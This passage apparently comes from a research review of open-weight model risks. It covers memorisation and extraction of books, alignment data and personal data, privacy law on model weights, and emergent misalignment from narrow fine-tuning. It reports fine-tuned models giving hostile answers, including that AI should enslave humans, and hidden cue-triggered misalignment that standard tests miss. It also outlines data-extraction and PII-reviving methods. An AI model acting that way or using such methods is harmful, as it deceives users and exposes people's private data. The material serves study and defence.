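For long passages, the probability that separates memorised from unmemorised text can be very low. Cooper and colleagues paired four books from Books3 with later books by the same writers, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel in the same series. They used Llama 3.1 70B to calculate $q$ for every overlapping 50-token passage. After removing passages that the later books quoted from older sources, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", they took the highest remaining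 probability in the later books as the cutoff. The cutoffs ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$, so a passage with a probability of one in a billion billion would still be far above every cutoff.

By this standard, *The Da Vinci Code* was 68.5% memorised, *The Hunger Games* 53.3% and Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* 31.3%, but the model had memorised almost nothing of the fourth book, the thriller *Killer Instinct*. The cutoffs come from one control book each and have no guaranteed error rate, so passages just above them are weak evidence of memorisation. Most of the result doesn't depend on these borderline passages, because with cutoffs 100,000 times higher the three figures were still 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

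Much of this text would never appear in practice. A passage with probability $q$ needs about $3/q$ tries for a 95% chance of appearing at least once, which is $3\times10^{21}$ tries when $q$ is $10^{-21}$. At a thousand tries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With up to 100,000 tries per passage, someone could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% if small differences were allowed.

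Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition of extractable memorisation. A text counts only if it passes the matched comparison and a realistic number of tries is almost certain to produce it. They use a limit of 100,000 tries as an example, but a patient person running their own copy of a small model could make many more. A search for high-probability continuations can also sometimes find in one run a passage that random sampling would take thousands of tries to produce.

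The difference between what a model has memorised and what it will output matters in court. In the book study, Cooper and colleagues point out that a model containing most of a novel might legally be a copy of it, even if nobody can practically extract it. Publishing the weights would then mean distributing copies. They also think memorisation is a poor basis for class actions, in which one case covers thousands of authors, because the amount memorised varies so much between books.

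Fine-tuning can raise a passage's probability, so text that can't be extracted from the released model may become extractable. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 and two closed models to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that weren't in the fine-tuning data, from prompts that only described the content. Cooper and colleagues include this study among those that rely on short matches without a matched comparison, so the 85–90% may be too high. This objection is much weaker for the longest copied passages, which exceeded 460 words.

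### Recovering post-training data

Most research on extraction concerns pre-training data, much of which is public. But models also memorise some of the examples that developers use in post-training, which are often secret and expensive to make.

*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that models are usually first trained on the chat format in post-training. Prompting a model with that format therefore tends to produce text like the post-training examples, and anyone running an open-weight model has complete control over the format. The researchers generated a million samples this way from OLMo 2 13B and compared them with the 939,000 examples from the first stage of its post-training, which its developers have published.

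Barbero and colleagues estimate that looking for matching characters would miss at least nine-tenths of the training data that can be extracted. In one case, the model wrote a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same problem, correct answer and worked solution as a training example, but different wrong answers. A standard measure of matching characters gave the pair 0.70 out of 1, well below the usual cutoff of 0.9 for a near copy. When they used a second model to compare meaning instead, the pair scored 0.99. They also extracted reinforcement learning examples from another open model, Open-Reasoner-Zero.

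Similar meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than 50 identical tokens. Many training examples follow templates, and a model that has learned a template can write a new question that happens to resemble one of the 939,000 training examples. The researchers chose a strict similarity cutoff of 0.95 after reading sample pairs, which makes such coincidental matches less likely but can't rule them out.

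It may not matter much to a competitor whether a recovered example is a copy or a close imitation. A base model trained on the generated data regained a meaningful part of the original model's performance. Companies already train new models on the output of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. If that output includes memorised examples, those companies are partly training on the other developer's data.

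## Personal data in released weights

The web pages that developers use for pre-training contain personal details, and companies often fine-tune models on much more private material, such as patient files and support tickets. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to recover the personal details a model has stored. Measuring how often they would succeed is difficult, because many personal details are easy to guess and a correct output may not have come from the training data.

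### Four kinds of harm

A model discloses personal data verbatim when it reproduces a training passage containing that data, such as an email signature with a phone number.

A model can also reveal a link between a person and a fact without copying any passage from its training data. If a user asks for a named patient's diagnosis, the model may give the right one in new words, and a search for copied text would miss the leak.

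A model can infer personal facts that were never in its training data. A few posts about a tram line and a school run may be enough for it to estimate the writer's city and age. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) points out that an inference about someone's health can count as specially protected data under European law, even though the model hasn't repeated any record. Removing the person's records from the training data wouldn't prevent such inferences, because the model makes them from general patterns.

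Someone may be able to prove that a particular person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' files, that proof reveals that the person was a patient there, even if the model never outputs any of the record.

### Why a correct guess proves little

A model's correct answer is evidence of memorisation only if the answer couldn't easily be guessed from the prompt. For example, a model asked to complete Maria Keller's email address might write "maria.keller" followed by the name of a popular email provider. This may well be right, but many people would have guessed the same.

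Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, examined this problem in 32 languages, using three multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters. They measured how much of each answer was already visible in the prompt:

$$c = \frac{\text{length of the longest run of characters that prompt and answer share}}{\text{length of the answer}}$$

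If the answer is the phone number 5550142 and the prompt contains the fax number 5550143, they share a run of six digits and $c$ is $6/7$, or about 0.86. A model that copied the fax number and changed its last digit at random would be right one time in nine.

Given the 100 tokens before each detail, the largest model correctly completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. For email addresses, $c$ averaged 0.90 in the successful cases and 0.50 in the failures. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When $c$ was below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. When the researchers asked for a named person's email address, the models were right less than 0.1% of the time, and about 80% of the correct answers were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the person's name. Eight methods of membership inference did little better than chance.

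Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies greatly overestimated the risk. Their own test could underestimate it, because it includes only examples with a low $c$ and so leaves out addresses that are easy to guess but that a model may also have memorised. They also studied only pre-training data and what an outsider could learn from the models' outputs.

### Personal data from public text

Some leaks are harder to explain as guesses from the prompt. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-J 6B, an open model whose training data included emails made public after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Across 5,000 prompts that named nobody, the model produced an average of 374 different email addresses from those emails. The prompts revealed none of these addresses, though a model that has learned a company's address format will sometimes produce a real one by combining common names.

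*Leak It* (2026) used 500 documents from the training data of the Pythia models, each containing an email address or a phone number. Each model got 32 tries to produce the address or number from the text before it. The researchers counted a leak only if the model did not also produce it after unrelated text, which excludes addresses so common that the model writes them anywhere. As model size rose from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the leak rate rose from 4.0% to 12.1% in prose and from 12.6% to 35.8% in code and similar files. The largest model leaked the address or number in about 83 of the 500 documents. Some of these could still be guesses, since the text before an address often includes its owner's name.

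Models can also leak memorized personal data when the prompt is translated into another language. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with English web passages that preceded 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers, and with French, Italian, Spanish and German translations of those passages. A web search for 200 translations of each type found no exact copies, so the models had probably never seen the translations. The table shows how many details four of the models completed correctly.

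| Model | Emails, English | Emails, French | Phone numbers, English | Phone numbers, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 726 | 121 | 495 | 18 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 442 | 70 | 256 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 329 | 195 | 388 | 111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 328 | 210 | 285 | 54 |

GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which are mainly English models, lost most of their correct answers when the test was translated, while the multilingual Llama and Qwen models still produced more than half of the email addresses they had produced before. A privacy test in one language can therefore miss personal data that a model leaks in another. GPT-J completed 11.3% of the Twitter handles, 15.5% of the email addresses and 16.5% of the phone numbers. The paper's claim that Twitter handles leak at the highest rate is, for English, mostly a result of the test containing more of them.

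Luo's objection applies here too, because names usually stay recognisable in translation and a multilingual model can guess an address from a name in any language. Nobody has confirmed that Llama and Qwen trained on these passages, either. The best sign of memorisation is that the models produced only about a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses when the English passages were paraphrased, although a paraphrase can also remove clues or move them further from the answer.

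This kind of leak often does little practical harm, because someone who has the 200 tokens before an address can usually find the web page it came from. The harm is greater if the page has since disappeared, perhaps because the person whose address it listed asked for its removal.

### Private records added by fine-tuning

The records a company uses to fine-tune a model have usually never been public, so a leak exposes new information. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) notes that fine-tuning data is also easier to study, because researchers who fine-tune a model themselves know exactly which records they added.

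In an early study, *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the Enron emails and reviews of health-care providers. They generated about 4 million tokens from each model without a prompt. They excluded personal details that the original GPT-2 also produced, to avoid counting what it had learned before fine-tuning. The table shows the share of personal details recovered in this test from the largest model, with ordinary training and with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any one record.

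| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary training | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 23.0% | 3.0% |
| Enron emails | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| Health-care reviews | 13.6% | 6.5% |

About 30% of the personal details that the ordinary model trained on court cases wrote were in its training data. An attacker who already has redacted documents can also use the model to recover the missing details. Given a court case with one detail blanked out and 100 candidates to fill the gap, the researchers' method picked the right one 70% of the time.

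Fine-tuning has a similar effect on diffusion language models, a newer kind that can fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one such model, LLaDA-8B, raised the share of email addresses it restored exactly from 1.4% to 40.5%, and of phone numbers from 0.3% to 28.9%. The low rates before fine-tuning show that few of these details were easy to guess.

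Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, studied which training choices cause such leaks. They split a set of records in half, trained one model on each half and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to a sensitive token:

$$\text{advantage} = \log p_{\text{trained on the record}} - \log p_{\text{trained on the other half}}$$

Patterns found in both halves, such as the usual format of an address, raise both probabilities and cancel out. If one model gives a patient's diagnosis a probability of 20% and the other gives it 1%, the advantage is $\log 20$, or about 3.

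Memorisation was worse with small datasets and high learning rates. It kept rising after the model stopped improving on new examples, until training had lasted roughly ten times as long as needed. Stopping training at the right time removed much of the memorisation but helped least with rare details, which are often the sensitive ones.

Models seem to memorise what they can't work out. In one experiment, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used a rule to give each fictional job applicant a number based on other facts in the file. When the rule was simple, the model learned it and memorised almost none of the numbers, but when the rule was too hard to learn, the model memorised which number belonged to which name.

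*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with secret codes planted in training examples. When the input already contained the code, the model learned to copy it and could not recall it later, even after many repetitions, but a few repetitions could be enough for recall when the model had to produce the code without seeing it. Leakage also depended on when a code appeared in training and which other codes were present, so low leakage for one set of planted codes may not hold for a company's real records.

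This may explain why hospital records have given mixed results. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge reports to write follow-up plans. Patients' names appeared in the inputs, but the models never had to produce them. The researchers gave each model the text before a name and the name's first letter. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 produced the right name 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times afterwards, but found only 15 different names in each test. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was right 83 times before fine-tuning and 48 times afterwards. The models could not have memorised these private reports before fine-tuning, so a study that tested only the fine-tuned versions would have mistaken many guesses for leaks.

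Most privacy tests of medical models assume an attacker who already has part of a patient's notes, according to *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026). That assumption fits a former employee or someone with a redacted copy of the notes better than a stranger who downloads the weights.

### Reviving private data

*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can bring back some personal details that a model had stopped giving out after earlier training, even if the new training uses no real private records. A developer could therefore reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that a model has forgotten a detail because it no longer gives it out.

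The researchers taught six models with up to 4 billion parameters 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails. They then trained the models on unrelated text, which made the addresses harder to recover. The table shows how many of 100 target addresses each model gave when asked, before and after the reviving step. The figures for after that step are averages over three runs.

| Model | Before | After |
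|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23 | 40.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42 | 63.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 55 | 72.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 21 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40 | 53.3 |

The gains range from 6 to 21 percentage points. Fine-tuning on 50 genuine pairs worked better, but only by 3 to 5 points for the two larger GPT-2 models. The effect didn't depend on the targets' names. When the new training used only invented people and contained none of the target addresses, GPT-2 Medium still rose to 57.3 and GPT-2 Large to 69.0.

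To check that the models weren't just getting better at guessing, Li and colleagues made the same change to a copy of GPT-2 Medium that had never seen the 100 targets. This copy gave 13 correct addresses both before and after the change, so earlier exposure evidently mattered. The comparison has a weakness, because the researchers fitted the change only to the exposed model, and it may work less well on other weights.

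The model made the 13 correct guesses because the researchers had derived each person's name from the email address, so an address beginning "alice.smith" belonged to Alice Smith. When they replaced the addresses with random strings, the model initially learned 95% of the pairs, but it reproduced only 1% after the unrelated training and still only 1% after the reviving step. In an earlier version of the experiment, excluding addresses at Enron's own domain also removed almost all of the gain. The method therefore seems to revive details that follow a pattern, and there is no sign that it would revive an arbitrary password or patient number.

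Explicit unlearning also blocked the revival. One version of GPT-2 Medium went from 71.0 to 71.3 of the 100 addresses, and a more strongly treated version stayed at 32. But the unlearning was far from complete, since even the stronger version still produced those 32 when prompted directly. Li and colleagues tested only one unlearning method on one small, old model.

### What the remedies cover

Removing duplicates reduces how often a model sees the same detail. Lukas and colleagues found that a detail that occurred twice as often leaked about twice as often. In the hospital reports, Szep and colleagues found only a weak relationship between repetition and leakage, with repetition explaining less than a quarter of the variation in what leaked. Deduplication also doesn't protect a record that occurs only once, and Lukas and colleagues found that such records leaked from ordinary models.

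Scrubbing means finding personal details in the training data and deleting or replacing them. One tool that Lukas and colleagues cite missed 3% of names and 20% of care-unit numbers in clinical notes. Removing every name would still leave other identifying facts, such as gender, birth date and postal code, which together identify between 63% and 87% of people in the United States.

Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies on 5,000 artificial medical records in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*. They added records for 100 extra patients, each taking a drug with an invented name, and tested whether the fine-tuned models had memorised the drug. Scrubbing, which removes identifiers, gave little protection because a drug name is not an identifier. Having another language model rewrite the records, with instructions to replace any unusual detail,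 gave a better balance of privacy and usefulness. The test suits that method, though, because an invented drug name is the kind of detail the model was instructed to replace.

Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies with a mathematical guarantee. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, $M$ the training procedure and $O$ any set of models it might produce. Training is differentially private if

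$$\Pr[M(D)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

Differential privacy requires that any outcome of training be almost as likely without a given record as with it. In practice, developers limit how far each example can move the weights and add random noise to every update. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail. With $\varepsilon = 1$, one record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. With $\varepsilon = 8$, a common choice and the value used for the figures from Lukas and colleagues, the limit is nearly 3,000 times. Because that guarantee is loose, the best evidence of protection at this level is the low leakage that researchers measured.

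The guarantee covers one record, or one user's records if the developer defines it that way. If ten colleagues mention someone's illness in their emails, the model can learn about the illness without depending much on any one email. The guarantee therefore protects people who wrote the data better than people mentioned in it. It also doesn't stop a model from inferring facts about someone from general patterns.

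Unlike refusal training, differential privacy provides a guarantee that still holds whatever anyone later does to the released weights, including fine-tuning, as long as they don't use the private records again. But it makes the model less useful. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that it removed most of the gains from fine-tuning. Their own method, which penalises a model during training for gaining too large an advantage on any token, brought memorisation close to that of an untrained model with little loss of usefulness, but it provides no comparable guarantee.

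Developers can also apply unlearning to personal data after training. Szep and colleagues found that it balanced privacy and performance more consistently than differential privacy, which was unstable to train. However, the research on hazardous knowledge described earlier found that unlearning often hides information without removing it. Work that Nazare and colleagues review also suggests that a fact unlearned in English typically survives in Spanish or Chinese.

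### Deletion requests after release

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data in many circumstances. Neel and Chang (2023), in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, name this right as the motivation for research on unlearning. A company can find and delete a row in a database, but a model has no separate entry for each person, so the developer has to retrain it without the person's data or try to make it unlearn that data. In the meantime, the provider of a closed model can at least block the person's name in the model's answers.

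The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't recall the old file or the modified copies others have made. Under the GDPR, a company that has made personal data public and must erase it has to take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing the data. But a developer often doesn't know who has downloaded a model, and the regulation doesn't apply to individuals who use data for purely personal purposes. A corrected version could also draw attention to what it omits, because anyone with both files can look for passages that have become much less probable.

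### Are the weights themselves personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Training on such data and producing it as output both fall under the regulation. It is less clear whether a file of weights does. If so, a company that merely stores or shares the file needs a legal basis, and people's rights of access and erasure apply to the model itself. The argument that weights are personal data has three steps:

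1. The weights contain information about particular people, and not only general patterns of language.
2. Someone could obtain that information and connect it to a person by means that people are reasonably likely to use.
3. The form in which information is stored doesn't matter, so weights that meet both conditions are personal data.

In a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a model's weights don't contain information about particular people, because the model breaks names into tokens and stores only mathematical relationships between them. It said tokens don't identify anything specific, unlike the IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers that EU courts have treated as personal data. It also argued that a correct answer about a person doesn't prove the model stores that information, since the model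 may have put the answer together by chance. The authority doubted that people are reasonably likely to use extraction attacks, which can take considerable effort. It concluded that storing a model is not processing personal data, and that people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model.

The authority was right that a correct answer can be a guess, as Luo and colleagues later showed for email addresses. Its point about tokens is weaker, because a compressed list of patients doesn't contain readable names either, yet nobody would call it anonymous. When a model reproduces long passages that it could not have guessed, the information must be in the weights in some form. The comparison with compression has limits too, because a model stores only a small part of its training data in recoverable form, and information about most people in the data may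 not be recoverable at all.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different approach in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must examine each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of extracting personal training data from it or obtaining such data through queries. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board also said that unlawful training can make later use of a model unlawful, unless the model is anonymous.

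The Board's test fits the technical evidence better, because models differ greatly in how much they memorise. It is also harder for open-weight models to pass, because people who hold the weights have more access to the model. But the Board did not say how small a likelihood must be to count as insignificant, and its opinion guides the authorities but does not bind the courts. KC and colleagues take a middle position. In their view, memorisation already needs a legal justification, but the harm grows as the information becomes accessible or moves into a new setting.

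Later developments have complicated both positions. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes may be personal data for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each could realistically identify the people. The European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR that November. Under such a test, the same weights could be personal data for someone who holds the matching documents but not for an ordinary user. A developer that publishes weights cannot safely assume that nobody who downloads them will have such documents.

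In the same month, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a copyright case about song lyrics, finding that a model's parameters contained copies of lyrics it had memorised. The ruling doesn't settle the question under data protection law, but the court rejected the idea that weights hold only abstract patterns.

If regulators apply the Board's test, a developer will need more than a set of prompts that failed to produce personal data. Counting guesses as leaks could make a harmless model look unlawful, so the test needs a matched comparison. It may also have to cover modified copies, because *Sleeping Secrets* used modest fine-tuning on small models, and regulators could well regard that as a means people are reasonably likely to use.

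## Unpredictable behaviour in modified and redistributed copies

Before releasing an open-weight model, developers test one set of weights, run in one way. People who download the model may run a copy that someone else has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. A copy is unpredictable if tests of the released model don't show how the copy behaves in use.

Let $r_E(M)$ be how often the released model $M$ misbehaves on the test prompts $E$, and let $r_Q(M')$ be how often the copy $M'$ misbehaves on the prompts $Q$ that people actually send it. The tests are then wrong by

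$$r_Q(M')-r_E(M)=\big[r_Q(M')-r_Q(M)\big]+\big[r_Q(M)-r_E(M)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of modifying the model or running it differently. The second is the effect of testing on unrepresentative prompts, which is a problem for closed models too. Suppose the released model misbehaves on 1% of test prompts and would misbehave on 2% of real ones, while the modified copy misbehaves on 12% of real ones. The tests then underestimate the copy's rate of misbehaviour by 11 percentage points, of which 10 come from the modification and 1 from the unrepresentative prompts.

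Ordinary sampling randomness and factual errors don't make a model unpredictable in this sense, because its failure rate is the same in tests and in use. If a model misbehaves in 2% of its answers, nobody can predict which answers will be bad, but about 20 in every 1,000 will be. Similarly, a model that gets a tenth of historical dates wrong both in tests and in use is inaccurate, but its error rate is predictable.

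A copy is unpredictable in this sense if harmless fine-tuning weakens its refusals, or if an edit meant to change its refusals also makes its answers about share prices more optimistic. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour much further from the subject of the training data.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for, in a study later published in *Nature*. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. On a set of questions unrelated to code, it also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model, according to Nature Asia. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

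Insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that it did not arise when the user asked for the insecure code for educational purposes, or when the training examples contained secure code. Ten examples can be enough to remove refusals, but this effect required many more. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, training on 500 different examples had little effect and 6,000 had a strong one.

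Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on two much larger open-weight models and two closed ones. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better behaviour.

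| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of the two open-weight models, so about a third of Qwen3's drop came from fine-tuning in general rather than from the security flaws.

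Turner and colleagues made the effect easier to study in 2025 by producing it in smaller open models, with datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. One of their set-ups trains a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which has only 8,192 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect with this set-up on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They saw no strong change on StrongREJECT, a test made up of harmful requests. Such a test can miss emergent misalignment because it mainly affects answers to harmless questions.

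Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about almost any subject seems to make it broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, and every dataset had this effect. Correct answers to the same questions did not. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, which is worrying for a developer who doesn't check a dataset closely. However, another language model had written these errors on request. When the researchers used text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

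### Different models, different changes

How a model changes depends on the model as well as the data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data, and they expressed each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

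$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

If a model gives deceptive answers 60% of the time before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, $\Delta$ is 0.5. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 |
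| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Size doesn't explain the order. Fine-tuning made Gemma 4 considerably more deceptive but barely changed its results on dangerous content, so a test for dangerous content alone would have missed the problem. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. Qwen3.8 barely changed. The researchers suspect that LoRA reached less of its unusual architecture, in which case another kind of fine-tuning might affect it more. They trained each combination only once, and AI judges scored the answers.

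Insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across these eight models on the eight questions that most studies use. This doesn't contradict GPT-4o's 20%, because the models and training settings differ, but neither result could have been predicted from the other. The insecure code did change the models in ways that those questions didn't detect, including a shift of 0.18 towards discrimination. Domingues and colleagues also compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

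### Explanations and doubts

The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training, and training on covertly harmful answers strengthens the villainous ones. Wang and colleagues looked for features in GPT-4o's activations that became stronger after training on bad advice. One of them, which they call the toxic persona, influenced misalignment most. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature caused as many as 62% of answers to be misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains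 and domination.

Giordani argues instead that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away alignment training, so the model goes back to behaving like a base model. In one of his tests, the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder and the version trained on insecure code gave similarly high probabilities to an answer about killing people, while the ordinary instruct version gave it a much lower one. But Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became just as broadly misaligned, so losing safety training can't be the whole cause. That version had still learned to be a helpful assistant, so it may have lost something else from post-training.

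Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters, rating each item from 0 to 5 ten times at a low temperature. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's ratings for the same character and question differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with 2 after secure code and none before fine-tuning. Secure code also made repeated answers less consistent, though usually by only one point. Harmful fine-tuning can make individual answers more random as well as change how often they are bad.

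In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that a model switches to an evil character. Using the model's activations before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering. The pattern did not appear when they instead instructed a model to act as an evil character.

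The correlation is probably inflated, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer. Prompts close to the advice datasets also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The finding is still compatible with persona features, because fine-tuning could strengthen a villainous character mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. It also suggests that people could predict some of the damage before training, but they would need the fine-tuning data, which someone who downloads a finished copy often doesn't have.

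Li and colleagues also found that misalignment rates were 52.5% lower on average when they rewrote the same content from advice into code. A direction in the activations that corresponds to misalignment in one model may not do so in another. For example, erasing the direction found after training on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned.

The measurements are also open to doubt. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules for borderline scores, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two odd but harmless datasets, one of unpopular aesthetic preferences and one of toilet-related answers, and found misalignment rates of 5.88% and 4.52% respectively. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that harmful content in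 the training data caused the misalignment, though the 20% rate for GPT-4o is harder to explain this way.

Rao and colleagues found that a difference in answer length can make retraining seem more effective than it is. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to correct the model and keep it well behaved through the second round of risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent quick recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

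### Copies that pass the usual tests

A developer who retests a fine-tuned copy can still miss misaligned behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing something poisonous. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its score on TruthfulQA didn't fall. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

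The same happened with insecure code, which the researchers mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the misalignment rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. But when they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the format of the coding examples, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in the training data. They saw the effect in the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 too.

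Further training on harmless examples doesn't reliably remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 such examples fully suppressed it, but Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and found that prompts with coding cues still brought it out. Mentioning an educational purpose in a prompt also triggered misbehaviour in GPT-4.1 models trained on the "educational" insecure code, which the original study had considered harmless.

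The first bracket in the formula above is large if users' prompts contain the cues, as they would for a coding assistant that constantly receives requests in code format. Retesting the copy on the standard prompts doesn't show this, because those prompts lack the cues.

### How a copy is stored and run

A copy can behave differently from the original even without further training. Quantisation saves memory by rounding every weight to one of a small set of values. Four bits per weight allow only 16 values. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3.

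Most of these errors are small and partly cancel out, but they can change which token is chosen when the scores are close. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a score of 10.0 and the first token of a compliant answer has 9.8. At a temperature of 1, the odds of refusing are $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22 to 1, which is a 55% chance if we ignore other tokens. If rounding shifts the difference by 0.4 in favour of complying, the chance of refusing drops to about 45%. If the software always picks the likeliest token, the same shift takes the model from always refusing that request to always complying.

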